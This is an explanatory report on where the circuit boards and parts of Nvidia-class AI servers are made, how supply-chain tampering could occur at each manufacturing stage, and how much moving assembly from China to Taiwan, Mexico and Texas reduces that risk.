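# Chinese-made circuit boards and components in AI servers assembled outside China

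## How an AI server is built and what tampering with it requires

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Companies now assemble many of these servers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, but many of the circuit boards and smaller parts inside still come from factories in China or Chinese-owned factories elsewhere. American officials worry that someone at one of those factories could alter a part before it reaches a data center. Mike Cadenazzi, the US assistant secretary of war for industrial base policy, told CNBC that chips, substrates and boards offer "multiple avenues of attack" (Read, 2026, *Hidden beneath AI chips, Chinese-made circuit boards raise national security concerns*).

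If a server's last factory is in Texas or Mexico but its board came from Guangdong, what changes for an attacker depends on what each factory along the way handles and what its staff know about the machine and its buyer.

### One server from the inside out

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 fills a rack and works as a single computer with 72 GPU packages. More than 350 factories in 30 countries contribute to its production, according to Nvidia (2026). *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the machine board by board and is the most detailed public account of its parts.

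The chip is at the center of the server. Each Rubin GPU has two large pieces of silicon and eight stacks of memory in one package. The contacts on the silicon are far too fine for an ordinary circuit board, so the package includes a chip substrate, a small, dense board that spreads those contacts out to a spacing the main board can match.

The main board starts as a bare board, which has layers of copper wiring but nothing mounted on it. The finished board in Vera Rubin carries two GPUs and one CPU, surrounded by passive components. These resistors, capacitors and inductors steady the supply voltage and condition signals. They have no logic and no firmware (the built-in software that runs a device). Wccftech's *Here's a Look at One of the World's Most Complex AI Systems* puts the total number of components in a Vera Rubin system at about a million.

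Connectors join one board to the next. In the previous generation, cables made many of these connections inside each tray (a flat drawer of the rack), and workers often damaged them during assembly. Nvidia has replaced them with plug-together connectors and a midplane, an upright circuit board across the middle of the tray. Chu and colleagues estimate that this and other changes have increased the area of high-grade circuit board about 2.3 times. More of the data moving inside the server therefore travels through copper wiring made by a circuit board manufacturer.

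An AI server's power supply lowers the voltage in steps. Shelves in the rack convert the building's alternating current to 50 volts, a converter on the underside of the main board lowers that to 12, and regulators near the processors lower it to about 1. These units are called power modules, and many have their own controller chip and stored settings.

The management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer that can start, monitor and update the server remotely. A disputed 2018 report of implants in servers involved this controller. In *SoK*, a 2025 review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor call it "a highly privileged peripheral with characteristically poor security". An attacker who controls it can change passwords and configurations much as an administrator would, so the wires leading to it are a potential target even though they are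 fairly slow.

The rack holds eighteen of these trays, nine switch trays, a backplane of roughly five thousand copper cables, and the power shelves.

### From design files to finished rack

Circuit board designers produce a schematic, which describes the components and how they connect, and a layout, which fixes where everything sits, according to BINUS's *Three Ways to Hack a Printed Circuit Board*. They convert the layout into files that describe the copper shapes, add a drill file with the position of every hole, and send the set to the fabricator. Most layouts also include empty footprints, which are places for parts that only some versions of the board use. An extra component would look less out of place on an empty footprint than squeezed in elsewhere.

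The fabricator's engineers first edit the design files, adjusting line widths to allow for the etching process and repeating the design across a larger production panel. Because these edits are routine, a malicious one would not look like a break-in.

Production starts with copper-clad sheets, which are glass cloth set in resin with copper foil on both faces. Workers print the wiring pattern onto the foil with a light-sensitive film and etch away the unwanted copper. They stack the etched sheets with half-cured resin and glass between them, then press the stack under heat until it sets into one board. After lamination, inspectors can see the inner layers only by X-raying the board or cutting it open. Machines drill holes through the stack, and a plating bath lines the holes with copper to connect the wiring on different layers. Workers then etch the outer faces and add a protective coating.

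The last step is an electrical test. Probes check that every intended connection conducts and that no unintended one does. The test uses a list of intended connections, normally the fabricator's own copy, so a board with altered wiring would pass if someone also changed the list to match.

AI servers are making all this harder to do and to check. The board that carries Vera Rubin's switch chips has 32 layers, according to Chu and colleagues. *China's AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs underneath* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that designs for the later Rubin Ultra are heading toward 78 layers, in materials so hard that drill bits wear out ten times faster than normal.

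In board assembly, the next step, machines place the chips and other parts on the bare board and an oven melts the solder that holds them. In final assembly, workers install the finished boards in a chassis and a rack with power supplies and cooling, then load firmware and test the complete system. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that putting together a Vera Rubin compute tray now takes five minutes, down from two hours, because workers slot in completed modules. These modules arrive with their cold plates (the metal blocks that carry coolant) already attached, and the plate on the main board covers the entire board. The final factory would therefore have to take apart modules built by others to inspect the boards inside.

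According to *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020), altering a chip after fabrication is generally considered infeasible, but anyone with access to a circuit board can still solder something onto it. Harrison and colleagues add that the features an attacker must manipulate are a hundred to a million times larger on a board than on a chip, so the tools are cheaper and easier to get.

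What people know differs from step to step as much as what they can touch.

| Step | What the staff hold | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Bare board fabrication | The wiring of every layer | Firmware, the full parts list, the buyer of a given unit |
| Board assembly | Parts list, placement data, sometimes firmware | The buyer of a given unit |
| Final assembly | Firmware, serial numbers, the customer's order | A view of the boards' inner layers |
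| Shipping | The finished machine and its address | Design files |

The column on buyers has an important exception. Most of a Vera Rubin tray is identical for every customer, but Nvidia lets customers substitute their own networking, power delivery and management modules, and the largest cloud companies usually design the management modules themselves. A factory that makes one of those parts may well know whose data center it is for.

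### Tampering, ownership and motive

Tampering and supply cut-offs are both real threats, but they work differently, and debate about Chinese-made boards often mixes them. Read's article, for instance, goes from a compromised board that makes a "missile malfunction" to shortages and a price rise of up to 40% in a month. A supplier can stop shipping without any access to the design, and the customer notices at once, whereas someone who tampers needs shipments to continue and the customer to notice nothing. Stockpiles and a second supplier help against a cut-off. A second supplier may also limit how many machines someone can tamper with from one factory, but it adds another factory to check. The electronics trade body IPC separates the two threats in its certification standard, *Trusted Electronic Designer, Fabricator and Assembler Requirements* (2023), which has one set of requirements for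 threats of disruption and another for protecting products from unauthorized access.

A factory may also be in one country and its owner in another. A plant in Thailand may belong to a company in Shenzhen, and a plant in Guangdong to one in Taipei. The local government can put pressure on the plant's workers, while the owner, who may answer to a different government, picks the managers and controls the computers that hold the design files. The IPC standard addresses both location and ownership, with separate requirements for organizations outside the United States and clauses on changes of ownership and management. Some chip buyers are also located in one country and owned from another. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes companies with American addresses and Chinese owners, some of which leased or resold advanced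 chips to firms in Southeast Asia. That case concerns who holds the chips, not whether anyone altered them.

An attacker may aim to steal data or to make the machine fail. Harrison and colleagues sort attacks by whether the machine is on the attacker's own desk or installed and in use during the attack. Altering a board at a factory falls into the second category, because the server ends up in someone else's building and the attacker may never see it again.

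Stealing data through altered hardware is difficult because the alteration has to reach readable data and then send it out through a network that the owner controls and probably watches. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. Leaking it would take between eleven and twelve days at one megabyte per second, and more than thirty years at one kilobyte per second. A password or an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes and could be sent in under a second even at the slower rate. A small implant would therefore be more useful for enabling a later intrusion over the network than for stealing the weights directly.

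A part that sabotages a server by cutting the power or corrupting a signal does not need to send data out. But the fault is hard to time. If it appears too early, the factory's tests catch it, and if it appears at random, the operator may replace the tray and blame poor quality.

Nvidia overstates the protection when it says that attestation, a cryptographic check of the hardware's identity and state, ensures that its Vera Rubin system is "tamper-proof". The company says the system also encrypts data on its high-speed links, which can make a tapped wire useless to a thief. But as Harrison and colleagues explain, encryption protects only exchanges in which both parts can run cryptographic protocols. It therefore can't protect a power regulator's analog inputs and outputs, and there are many ways to destroy a board without using code or data.

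### Five tests for any part

Researchers classify board tampering by the stage at which it happens, its location on the board, what triggers it and what it does. *Week 7* (2026), a set of lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, gives one such scheme. Five questions are mostly enough to judge a tier of the supply chain, meaning one level such as bare boards or passive components.

1. Can someone alter the part at this tier? This takes physical access or control of the design data, and enough knowledge to make a change that does something.
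2. Does the part touch a useful signal or supply line? A mounting bracket does not. A wire to the management controller does.
3. Can the attacker aim the change at a chosen buyer? If not, the alteration goes into every unit, and each one is another chance of discovery.
4. Would the change survive inspection? Inspectors often compare a board with a golden sample, a unit they know to be untampered. The 2020 benchmarking paper expects an attacker who faces such a comparison to prefer the inner layers.
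5. Could the change steal data, or could it only cause failure?

In a hypothetical case, a fabricator in Guangdong makes the front panel for a server that another company assembles in Shenzhen, in the same province. The panel is a small board with two copper layers, a power button, a status light and a temperature sensor that sends readings to the management controller.

The fabricator can certainly alter the panel, and if the same plant mounts the parts, it can swap those too. The panel also gives an attacker useful access. Model weights never cross it, but its button can turn the server off, and its sensor is connected to the management controller. According to the UNSW notes, I2C, a two-wire link common between small chips, has no protection against a device that poses as the controlling device.

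Targeting a particular customer is much harder, because the fabricator ships ten thousand identical panels without knowing which will go to an AI company and which to a supermarket chain. Tampering is also hard to hide from inspectors. A two-layer board has no inner layers, and comparing a photograph of the board with a golden sample (a board known to be good) would reveal an added part. A slightly thinned copper line might pass inspection, though.

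Tampering with the panel could plausibly make the server fail, because a false report of overheating could shut it down. Data theft is unlikely. The panel has no network connection, so an attacker would first have to take over the management controller through the sensor line, and that would depend on a flaw in firmware the fabricator has probably never seen.

If a single cloud company orders the panel to its own design, the fabricator knows where every unit is going, which reverses the third answer and can change the verdict.

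If final assembly of this server moves from Shenzhen to Texas, the panel still comes from the same plant, with the same wiring and the same line to the controller. The move does remove a group of people in China who had access to both the finished machine and the customer's order at the same time. It also lets the Texas plant check incoming panels against a golden sample, but this helps only if someone there does the check.

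## Which steps left China when server assembly moved

Most board assembly and final assembly of the Nvidia systems that American companies buy now happens outside mainland China. Manufacturers mount the chips in Taiwan and, since July 2026, in Texas, and they build racks in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. Workers in China lost some of this work in the move, but many bare boards and small parts are still made there.

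### The move so far

Before 2018, the Taiwanese contract manufacturers that build most of the world's servers assembled most of their boards in mainland China. They often finished the machines in Mexico, the United States or Europe, close to the customer. After the US government put tariffs on many Chinese goods in 2018, including computer motherboards, the manufacturers began moving board assembly for American customers to Taiwan, and later to Mexico and Southeast Asia. US export controls have also restricted shipments of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which is another reason to mount those chips on boards elsewhere.

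In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would produce up to half a trillion dollars of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. Foxconn and Wistron, both Taiwanese companies, would build the systems in Texas, Foxconn in Houston and Wistron near Dallas. Nvidia expected mass production to ramp up in 12 to 15 months.

Wistron opened its factory in Fort Worth on July 21, 2026. The factory makes the GB300 superchip, a board with two GPUs and a CPU, and will later make the board for Vera Rubin, the next generation. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* gives a target of tens of thousands of boards a month this year. A GB300 rack holds 36 boards, so every ten thousand would fill about 280 racks.

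Wistron's Texas factory still accounts for only about 5% of Nvidia's output, according to Jensen Huang, cited in TrendForce's *Wistron Produces First U.S.-Made GB300 Baseboard*. Wistron plans a second Texas plant with twice the capacity, which would bring the two to 15% of mid-2026 output. But Huang also says demand doubles every year, and if output kept up, the two plants' share would fall to 7.5% a year later.

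Nvidia has not said where the rest of its boards come from, but much of the work is probably done in Taiwan. Gordon (2026) reports in *How Wistron's early Nvidia bet made it an unsung winner* that as soon as Wistron opened a new server plant in Zhubei, Taiwan, Nvidia booked its entire capacity through 2026. Wistron then leased a nearby textile factory to expand production.

Gordon also asked Wistron's chairman, Simon Lin, why the company went to Texas. Wistron had considered an American plant for years but committed to one in August 2025, when President Trump was threatening a 32% tariff on imports from Taiwan. Lin called the decision "slightly forced by tariffs" but reasonable in hindsight, partly because an AI server can weigh more than six tons and is awkward to fly or ship. Lin's reasons did not include tampering. Because the threatened tariff was on Taiwan, the factory moved work that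 might otherwise have stayed there, rather than work that was in China.

Wiwynn, another Taiwanese server maker, opened a plant in Socorro, Texas, in September 2026 as part of a $1.6 billion investment. Yu (2026), in *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub*, attributes the move to cloud companies that want more production in North America. Wiwynn is also expanding in Mexico and hopes to double its capacity by 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Wiwynn expands US, Mexico plants, aiming to double capacity by 2027*. The company used to lease its North American factories but is now buying land, which suggests it expects to stay.

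Foxconn said in 2024 that it was building the world's largest plant for Nvidia's GB200 servers in Mexico. It is now increasing AI server production in Mexico and the United States (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico*). Its Texas plant will start mass-producing Vera Rubin systems in shipping-container form in early 2027, according to DIGITIMES (2026, *鴻海搶頭香 德州廠2027年初量產NVIDIA Vera Rubin模組化AI貨櫃*). Foxconn wants to build half of the world's AI servers, and Udinmwen (2026, *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*) reports that customers have already booked its capacity through 2028. Buyers who dislike where Foxconn gets its boards may find it hard to switch suppliers.

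Quanta builds servers in Taiwan, California and Tennessee. Supermicro has plants in California, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia. Pegatron planned to start making Nvidia servers in Texas in March 2026, according to *Pegatron eyes 1Q26 production launch for Texas plant with Nvidia GB300 servers* (Liao and Chen). But *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026) calls the plant Wistron opened in July the first of its kind among Nvidia's contract manufacturers. Either Pegatron started late or the two reports count different things.

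Since January 2024, eight Taiwanese manufacturers have disclosed factory deals and plans in Texas totaling US$2.9 billion (Wang, 2026, *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*). That is nearly half of what they have committed to factory sites across the United States, which implies a national total of about $6 billion.

Some companies that assemble servers outside China are Chinese-owned or still operate in China. The Vera Rubin system builders that Pipeline lists include Lenovo, a Chinese company with server plants in Mexico and Hungary. Wistron is Taiwanese but still has operations in mainland China alongside its newer ones elsewhere.

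### What the assembly levels cover

Manufacturers use a scale from L1 to L12 to describe how complete a server is when it leaves them. GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels* notes that the scope of each level varies with the manufacturer and the product, and L6 has two meanings that matter here.

At L6 in AMAX's *Server Manufacturing Levels Defined*, workers install a motherboard in a chassis and power it on for the first time, usually without processors or memory. They add expansion cards at L7, drives at L8, and processors and memory at L9. Nvidia's systems don't fit this sequence, because the GPUs and CPU are on the board from the start. For Vera Rubin, Chu and colleagues use L6 to mean the stage when a factory mounts the parts on a bare board and attaches the cold plate.

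| Level | Ordinary server | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| L6 | Motherboard in a chassis, most processors and memory missing | Populated board with its cold plate attached |
| L10 | Complete, tested server, often with firmware loaded | Finished modules slotted into a tray |
| L11 | Servers, switches, power and cables in a tested rack | Compute and switch trays in a tested rack |
| L12 | Several racks tested as a cluster | Several racks tested as a cluster |

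TrendForce reports that the Fort Worth plant does L6 assembly and testing. The plant makes finished superchip boards, so L6 there almost certainly means assembling boards rather than empty servers. Texas therefore now has some board assembly as well as racking. Most other American announcements refer only to "servers", which could mean anything from mounting chips to bolting finished trays into a rack.

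Nvidia may also be changing how work is divided between board makers and rack builders. Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* describes an unofficial J.P. Morgan report predicting that Nvidia would supply complete L10 trays for Vera Rubin. For the GB200, Nvidia supplied a populated board, roughly L7 or L8, and its partners built the rest of the tray. If the report is right, many companies that build Vera Rubin servers will receive closed, tested trays and install them in racks. They will still add their own management software and run the final tests, but they will have less reason to open a tray and inspect its contents.

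The twelve levels in AMAX's list begin with molded and unpainted parts and work up through the chassis. None of them includes fabricating bare circuit boards, so a company could do every level in Texas and still buy its boards from Guangdong.

### Country of origin

A buyer can't use the country of origin on a customs form to find out where the boards came from. US customs officers assign an imported product to the last country where it underwent a "substantial transformation", rather than adding up its parts by country. A substantial transformation is a change into a new article with a different name, character or use.

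Customs rulings have generally treated soldering a large number of parts onto a bare board as a substantial transformation. A bare board made in Guangdong and fitted with chips in Taiwan therefore usually enters the United States as a Taiwanese product, even though the Guangdong factory made all of its wiring.

Plugging finished modules together is less likely to change a product's country of origin. If workers in Mexico slot Taiwanese modules into a tray in five minutes, customs may still treat the tray as Taiwanese when it sets the tariff. The customs form would then omit both the country where the bare board was made and Mexico, where the final assembly took place.

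When a rack is assembled in Texas, customs deals only with the imported boards and parts that go into it, because the finished rack never crosses the border. In advertising, the Federal Trade Commission lets a company call a product "Made in USA" without qualification only if all or virtually all of it is American. An AI server with parts from dozens of countries would be unlikely to meet that standard. In 2025, Nvidia said it would produce supercomputers "entirely in the U.S." Its announcement listed chip production, packaging, testing and system assembly, but did not name a company that would make bare boards.

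The origin rule works well enough for its purpose, which is setting tariffs, but a buyer worried about tampering needs a record of the name and location of each factory that handled each board.

### One compute tray, two routes

Suppose a factory in Guangdong makes the bare main board for a compute tray bound for a data center in Texas. The board could stay in China until it is part of a finished rack, or it could go to a plant in Taiwan that mounts the parts and then to a plant in Texas that builds the tray and rack. Much of the industry now uses something like the second route.

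| Step | All-China route | Split route | What changes for an attacker in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare board | Engineers, operators and testers in Guangdong | The same people | Nothing |
| Transport to the board plant | Chinese truck | Freight companies and customs in China and Taiwan | More people handle the boards, but the boxes do not name the final buyer |
| Board assembly | Machine operators, testers and repair staff in China | The same jobs in Taiwan | No direct access to add a chip |
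| Transport of finished boards | Chinese truck | Air freight to Texas | A new leg, outside China |
| Tray and rack | Assemblers, firmware staff and testers in China | The same jobs in Texas | No access to final firmware loading or the customer's order |
| Delivery | Freight companies and customs in China and the US, then an American truck | American truck | No access to the finished rack on its way out of China |

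The attacker loses the most access at the tray and rack stage. On the all-China route, a firmware technician could load altered code onto one customer's machines without changing the hardware, so a photograph or an X-ray of the board would not reveal it. On the split route, that technician works in Texas, and an attacker in China would have to recruit someone there or break into the plant's network.

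Adding a chip also gets harder, because the attacker would need help from somebody in Taiwan to put an extra component on the finished surface. On either route, the Guangdong fabricator can still change the copper wiring. Repair staff are a particular risk on both routes, because they remove and replace parts by hand and a little fresh solder on a repaired board is normal.

Parts can still be altered in China after assembly moves, because the Taiwanese plant may buy its resistors, capacitors and power modules from the same Chinese suppliers the Chinese plant would have used. If somebody alters those parts before they ship, the plant in Taiwan mounts them unknowingly. Preinstalled firmware carries the same risk. A power module may be configured before it reaches the board, and a management or network module may come with working code. Staff in Texas can overwrite some of this, but only on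 devices that allow it and for which they have a trusted copy.

The split route also involves more shipping, because the board crosses an international border twice, once bare and once populated. On the all-China route it crosses once, inside a finished rack. Each crossing adds warehouses, drivers and customs staff, and so more opportunities for interdiction (intercepting equipment in transit and altering it). These opportunities are less useful to an attacker than the one that disappears, which is intercepting a finished rack as it leaves China. The rack has firmware, serial numbers and, quite possibly, the data center's address, while a crate of bare boards bound for Taiwan contains nothing that runs and is addressed to a factory.

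Moving board assembly to Mexico instead of Taiwan gives a similar result, except that the boards cross the border by truck instead of flying to Texas. When Wistron mounts the parts in Fort Worth, the bare board can go there straight from the fabricator, so nobody in a third country needs to handle a populated board. The fabricator still has access to the bare board, however.

### How much the move achieves

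The best argument for moving final assembly is that an attacker could do the most with the least effort at this step, because the staff have the machine, its firmware and the customer's order together. GIGABYTE describes manufacturers configuring the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and the management controller at L10, then matching firmware versions across the rack at L11. Equus, which builds servers to order, includes customer-specific BIOS settings in its assembly procedure, so its workers must know whose machine they are configuring.

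This step can meet all five tests for a useful insertion point. An attacker here can still change the machine, can reach the management controller, and can identify the target from the order. Altered firmware can escape a physical inspection, and it could help to steal data as well as cause a failure. No earlier supplier has all of these advantages, except perhaps one that makes a custom module for a known customer. Moving this step out of China removes the most convenient opportunity for an attacker who relies on access to Chinese factories.

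Moving board assembly out of China matters for the same reason, though less. It removes an attacker's chance to add a chip there and test whether it works on the populated board. An attacker with access only to the bare board has to get the change right without seeing the finished product run, unless someone later in the supply chain helps.

Moving a plant does not by itself make it secure. Lin told Gordon that Wistron trained its Texas workers "from scratch" and shipped in its equipment from Southeast Asia because it couldn't buy what it needed in the United States. New staff, even if trustworthy, may be slower to notice an unfamiliar part. The plant also gets design files and test procedures from elsewhere in the company. If those come from a site in China, someone there could alter the reference that the Texas plant uses to check its boards.

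The main argument against relying on the move for security is that the later factories use boards and components as they arrive. They do not remake a board's inner wiring or open each capacitor. Their tests show that a server works, but a well-designed alteration would let it work until the attacker wanted it to fail. A stricter plant could compare incoming boards with a golden sample or X-ray some of them, whether it was in Shenzhen or Texas. The advantage of the new location is more confidence that the inspectors are not working for the attacker.

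Targeting is also easier with an AI server's main board than with a generic part such as the front panel. A factory that makes the main board for an Nvidia rack knows that nearly every unit will go into an AI data center, though it may not know which one. That is a serious problem for an attacker who wants one company's model weights, because altering every board multiplies the risk of discovery. But an attacker who wants the ability to disrupt American AI data centers in general needs little more than the part number to choose which boards to alter. The factory that makes the board still knows that number when final assembly moves to Texas.

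## Where the boards and parts of an AI server are made

Factories in mainland China make more than half of the world's bare boards, but Chinese-owned companies account for about 38% of the market, because many plants in China belong to Taiwanese, Japanese or American firms. China makes a large share of the boards in AI servers but a small share of the chip substrates that connect the GPUs to them. The biggest makers of capacitors, connectors and power modules are mostly foreign companies with some plants in China.

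### Bare boards of every kind

The most quoted figure for China's share of circuit boards comes from the Printed Circuit Board Association of America, which represents American board makers. Its executive director, David Schild, told CNBC in June 2026 that six in ten boards now come from mainland China. Read reports that the association puts the American share at 4%, down from about 30%. A year earlier, Schild (2025), in *Testimony Before U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, put China's share at "more than 50 percent" and Asia's as a whole at 90%.

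Schild did not explain in the testimony how the association arrived at its numbers, and the association lobbies for subsidies, so it gains when American dependence looks severe. But a larger trade body, the Global Electronics Association (called IPC until 2025), puts the American share of world output even lower, at about 3%, and Europe's at 1% to 2%, according to 财联社's *美国行业协会预警：全球电路板短缺危机正在蔓延* (2026), a Chinese news report.

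The Taiwan Printed Circuit Association (TPCA) instead counts output by owner, including each company's plants abroad. By that count, Chinese companies had 38.0% of the market in 2025 and made 94.1% of their output in China, according to Evertiq's *AI pushes Asia’s PCB makers upmarket, but materials hold them back* (2026). Together, these figures imply that Chinese-owned plants in China made about 36% of world output. If Schild's figure of six in ten is right, the other 24 points, or two in every five boards made in China, come from foreign-owned plants. This estimate is rough because the two sources may not measure the same thing.

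Taiwanese companies probably own many of those plants. They account for nearly 30% of world circuit board output, according to figures from the research firm Prismark reported in TechNews' *Prismark：AI 推升 PCB 市場成長 16.7%，台廠占全球近三成產值* (2026). If they made 60% of that in China, they would account for 18 of the 24 percentage points, and Japanese, Korean and American companies could plausibly account for the rest.

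The size of the whole market is uncertain. Prismark puts it at US$85.8 billion for 2025, while TPCA's *AI Reshapes the Industry Landscape* (2026) puts it at US$92.4 billion. The Chinese-owned share would be about 41% of Prismark's total, instead of 38% of TPCA's.

A buyer who wants to avoid Chinese boards has to decide whether to exclude them by who owns the factory or by where it is. Excluding only Chinese-owned factories would still allow perhaps two-fifths of the boards made in China, while excluding only factories in China would allow boards from Chinese-owned plants in Thailand.

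Boards bought from an American company may also be made partly or entirely in China. Schild testified that some American fabricators order boards from Chinese factories and resell them at a markup. Others have the layers laminated in China, which seals in the inner wiring, and finish the boards in the United States.

### Victory Giant and the boards for AI servers

Read goes further on AI, writing that "nearly all" AI circuit boards, for Nvidia and others, are made in China, but gives no figure or source. A better guide is the prospectus that Victory Giant published in April 2026 to sell shares in Hong Kong. Victory Giant is a board maker in Huizhou, Guangdong, that supplies Nvidia.

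Victory Giant Technology's *Global Offering* includes a ranking by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan of companies that sell boards for AI and high-performance computing. The category is broader than AI servers because it covers accelerator cards, servers and data center switches. Victory Giant does not name its rivals, but it gives their founding dates and stock exchanges, which are usually enough to identify them.

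A second ranking covers the densest boards. A fabricator makes these by adding thin layers to both faces of an ordinary multilayer core and connecting them with tiny laser-drilled holes. The industry calls this high-density interconnect (HDI). Frost & Sullivan counts a board as "high-build-up" if it has at least three added layers on each side. Victory Giant mass-produces a 24-layer version, with six layers on each side of a 12-layer core.

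| Seller, first half of 2025 | Based in | Share of AI and high-performance boards | Share of high-build-up boards for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory Giant | Guangdong | 13.8% | 44.6% |
| Company A, probably WUS | Jiangsu | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Company B, probably Shennan Circuits | Guangdong | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Company C, probably Kinwong | Guangdong | 4.6% | Outside the top ten |
| Company D, probably TTM | United States | 4.6% | 4.3% |
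| Company E, probably Dongshan Precision | Jiangsu | 3.6% | Outside the top ten |
| Rest of the top ten | Mostly Taiwan | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Top ten together | | 45.2% | 54.3% |

Victory Giant's revenue from AI and high-performance boards rose nearly twelvefold, from RMB 707 million in 2024 to RMB 8.3 billion in 2025. Their share of the company's revenue rose from 7% to 43%.

Most of Victory Giant's growth came from sales to places where other companies mount the chips on its boards. Its sales to Taiwan rose from RMB 334 million to RMB 4.9 billion in a year, and its sales to Vietnam tripled to RMB 3.2 billion. The United States accounted for less than 5% of revenue. The largest customer, a Taiwanese manufacturer whose description fits Foxconn, accounted for 30%, while direct sales to a company whose description fits Nvidia accounted for only 4%. A board can therefore end up in an American data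 center even if the fabricator didn't sell it to an American company.

Victory Giant also knows a good deal about what its boards are for, because its engineers help design them. They typically start work two to three years before the customer's product launch, draw up design files and a prototype, and refine them with the customer's engineers.

At the end of 2025 the company had plants in Huizhou, in Changsha and Yiyang in Hunan province, and in Ayutthaya, Thailand, and Melaka, Malaysia. Only the Huizhou plant was listed as making HDI boards. The Thai plant made ordinary multilayer boards, and the Malaysian plant made flexible circuits. If the 44.6% figure is right, the Chinese city of Huizhou supplied nearly half of the market for the densest AI boards in early 2025.

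### How far to trust the rankings

Victory Giant paid Frost & Sullivan RMB 400,000 for the research and used it to sell shares, so it stood to gain from a market definition that ranked it first. The revenue figures are more reliable than the market-share figures because they come from the company's accounts.

The shares for 2024 and 2025 are also hard to reconcile. Victory Giant's share of high-build-up AI boards rose from 1.8% in 2024 to 44.6% in the first half of 2025. A few large orders could explain the increase, since its sales of these boards grew from RMB 162 million in all of 2024 to RMB 2.8 billion in those six months.

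The ten largest sellers had only 14.4% of the 2024 market between them, and the tenth sold RMB 18 million worth. More than 400 smaller companies would be needed to account for the remaining RMB 7.6 billion or so. That is hard to believe for a product that needs expensive machines and a long approval process with each customer. The same calculation for early 2025 gives about 200 companies.

Either Frost & Sullivan's estimate of the total is too high or the ranking leaves out some large sellers. If the total is too high, the leading companies' real shares are larger than the table shows. If large sellers are missing, the prospectus does not show where their plants are.

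### From "most" to "nearly all"

The top ten companies in AI and high-performance boards hold 45.2% of the market, including 35.0% held by mainland Chinese companies. The 35.0% is a minimum for Chinese ownership, because companies outside the ranking hold more than half of the market, but it is well short of "nearly all". Counting every board from the American and Taiwanese companies in the ranking as made in China would raise the total only to 45.2%.

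This estimate assumes that those companies resemble the top ten, where Chinese firms have 77% of sales, and that Chinese firms make 94% of their AI boards in China, as they do with boards in general. China's share is then about 84% if the American and Taiwanese firms make half of their AI boards there, and about 95% if they make all of them there.

"Nearly all" is therefore true only if foreign companies make almost all of their AI boards in China. They have large plants there. TTM, one of two public companies that still make boards in the United States, has several in Guangdong. Compeq and Unimicron, the Taiwanese companies that best fit two of the other descriptions, have plants in Huizhou and Kunshan respectively. But TTM also has a plant in Malaysia, and the Taiwanese companies also make advanced boards in Taiwan.

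"Most" is well supported, and a figure above 80% is plausible. The figure may be even higher for the GPU boards in Nvidia's own systems, because Victory Giant had so much of the high-build-up market in 2025. Suppliers change between product generations, so a share from early 2025 is weak evidence about a server that ships in 2027.

A company's nationality can also depend on whether it is classified by headquarters or by controlling shareholder. WUS has its headquarters and main plants in Jiangsu and its shares trade in Shenzhen, but a Taiwanese family founded the company and controls it.

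### Chinese-owned plants outside China

Chinese companies made 5.9% of their boards abroad in 2025, according to a Taiwanese news report on the TPCA study (蘇, 2026, *全球PCB市場版圖洗牌 中日韓合計市占逾六成*). Those boards were worth about US$2.1 billion, or 2.2% of the world market. Thailand is the companies' main overseas base. In late 2025, TPCA (2025) estimated that Chinese-funded plants there made about 1.7% of Chinese companies' total output, and expected new factories to have poor yields at first.

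The plants are small so far, but 蘇 reports that Chinese companies are directing their new Thai capacity at HDI and high-layer-count boards for AI servers, and that their materials and equipment suppliers are following them. Victory Giant is adding capacity for both kinds of board in Ayutthaya and at a new plant in Bắc Ninh, Vietnam. At full output, its new Thai facility could make 1.5 million square meters a year, compared with a capacity of 9.8 million for the whole company in 2025.

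Making the boards in Ayutthaya, Thailand, rather than in China only partly addresses a buyer's concerns about tampering, because the factory is still under Chinese management, which may well keep the design files and test programs in Huizhou.

Some new plants in the region have non-Chinese owners. Evertiq reports that Japanese companies are investing in boards for AI servers in Vietnam. Taiwanese companies are also rethinking what their Southeast Asian factories should make, according to Wang (2026) in *How AI boom spurs Taiwan's PCB makers to rethink their Southeast Asia*.

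### Expansion and shortage in 2026

The new plants abroad are small compared with the expansion inside China. Forty-six listed Chinese board makers spent RMB 39.1 billion on plant, equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026, up 124% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *물량·가격 함께 오른 中 PCB 업계...AI 컴퓨팅이 성장 견인* (2026). China's exports of boards with four or more layers rose 48% in the same period, to US$10.9 billion. Cao (2026) reports in *China’s circuit-board makers push capex towards record to feed AI boom* that more than 20 companies had announced expansion plans by July.

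Commitments to new circuit board capacity in China in 2026 total more than RMB 70 billion, according to Li (2026) in *ZDT-led China PCB expansion tops US$10 billion*. Taiwan's Zhen Ding led this investment while server assembly for American customers was leaving China.

TPCA expects Chinese-owned output to grow 34.1% in 2026, to US$47.7 billion. That would be 45% of the US$105.2 billion world total it forecast in January. The January forecast is probably out of date, because later TPCA figures imply a world total as high as US$120 billion. The Chinese-owned share of that total would be about 40%, and the share is rising in either case.

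Demand is growing faster than this capacity. On November 18, 2026, the Global Electronics Association issued an alert about shortages at every stage from glass cloth to finished boards. It expects the bottleneck to last at least through the first half of 2027 and sees no meaningful relief before mid-2028. Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026) reports that AI is taking up the scarce capacity. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reports that HP and Dell are struggling to secure boards for 2027 and that some orders take up to 30 months.

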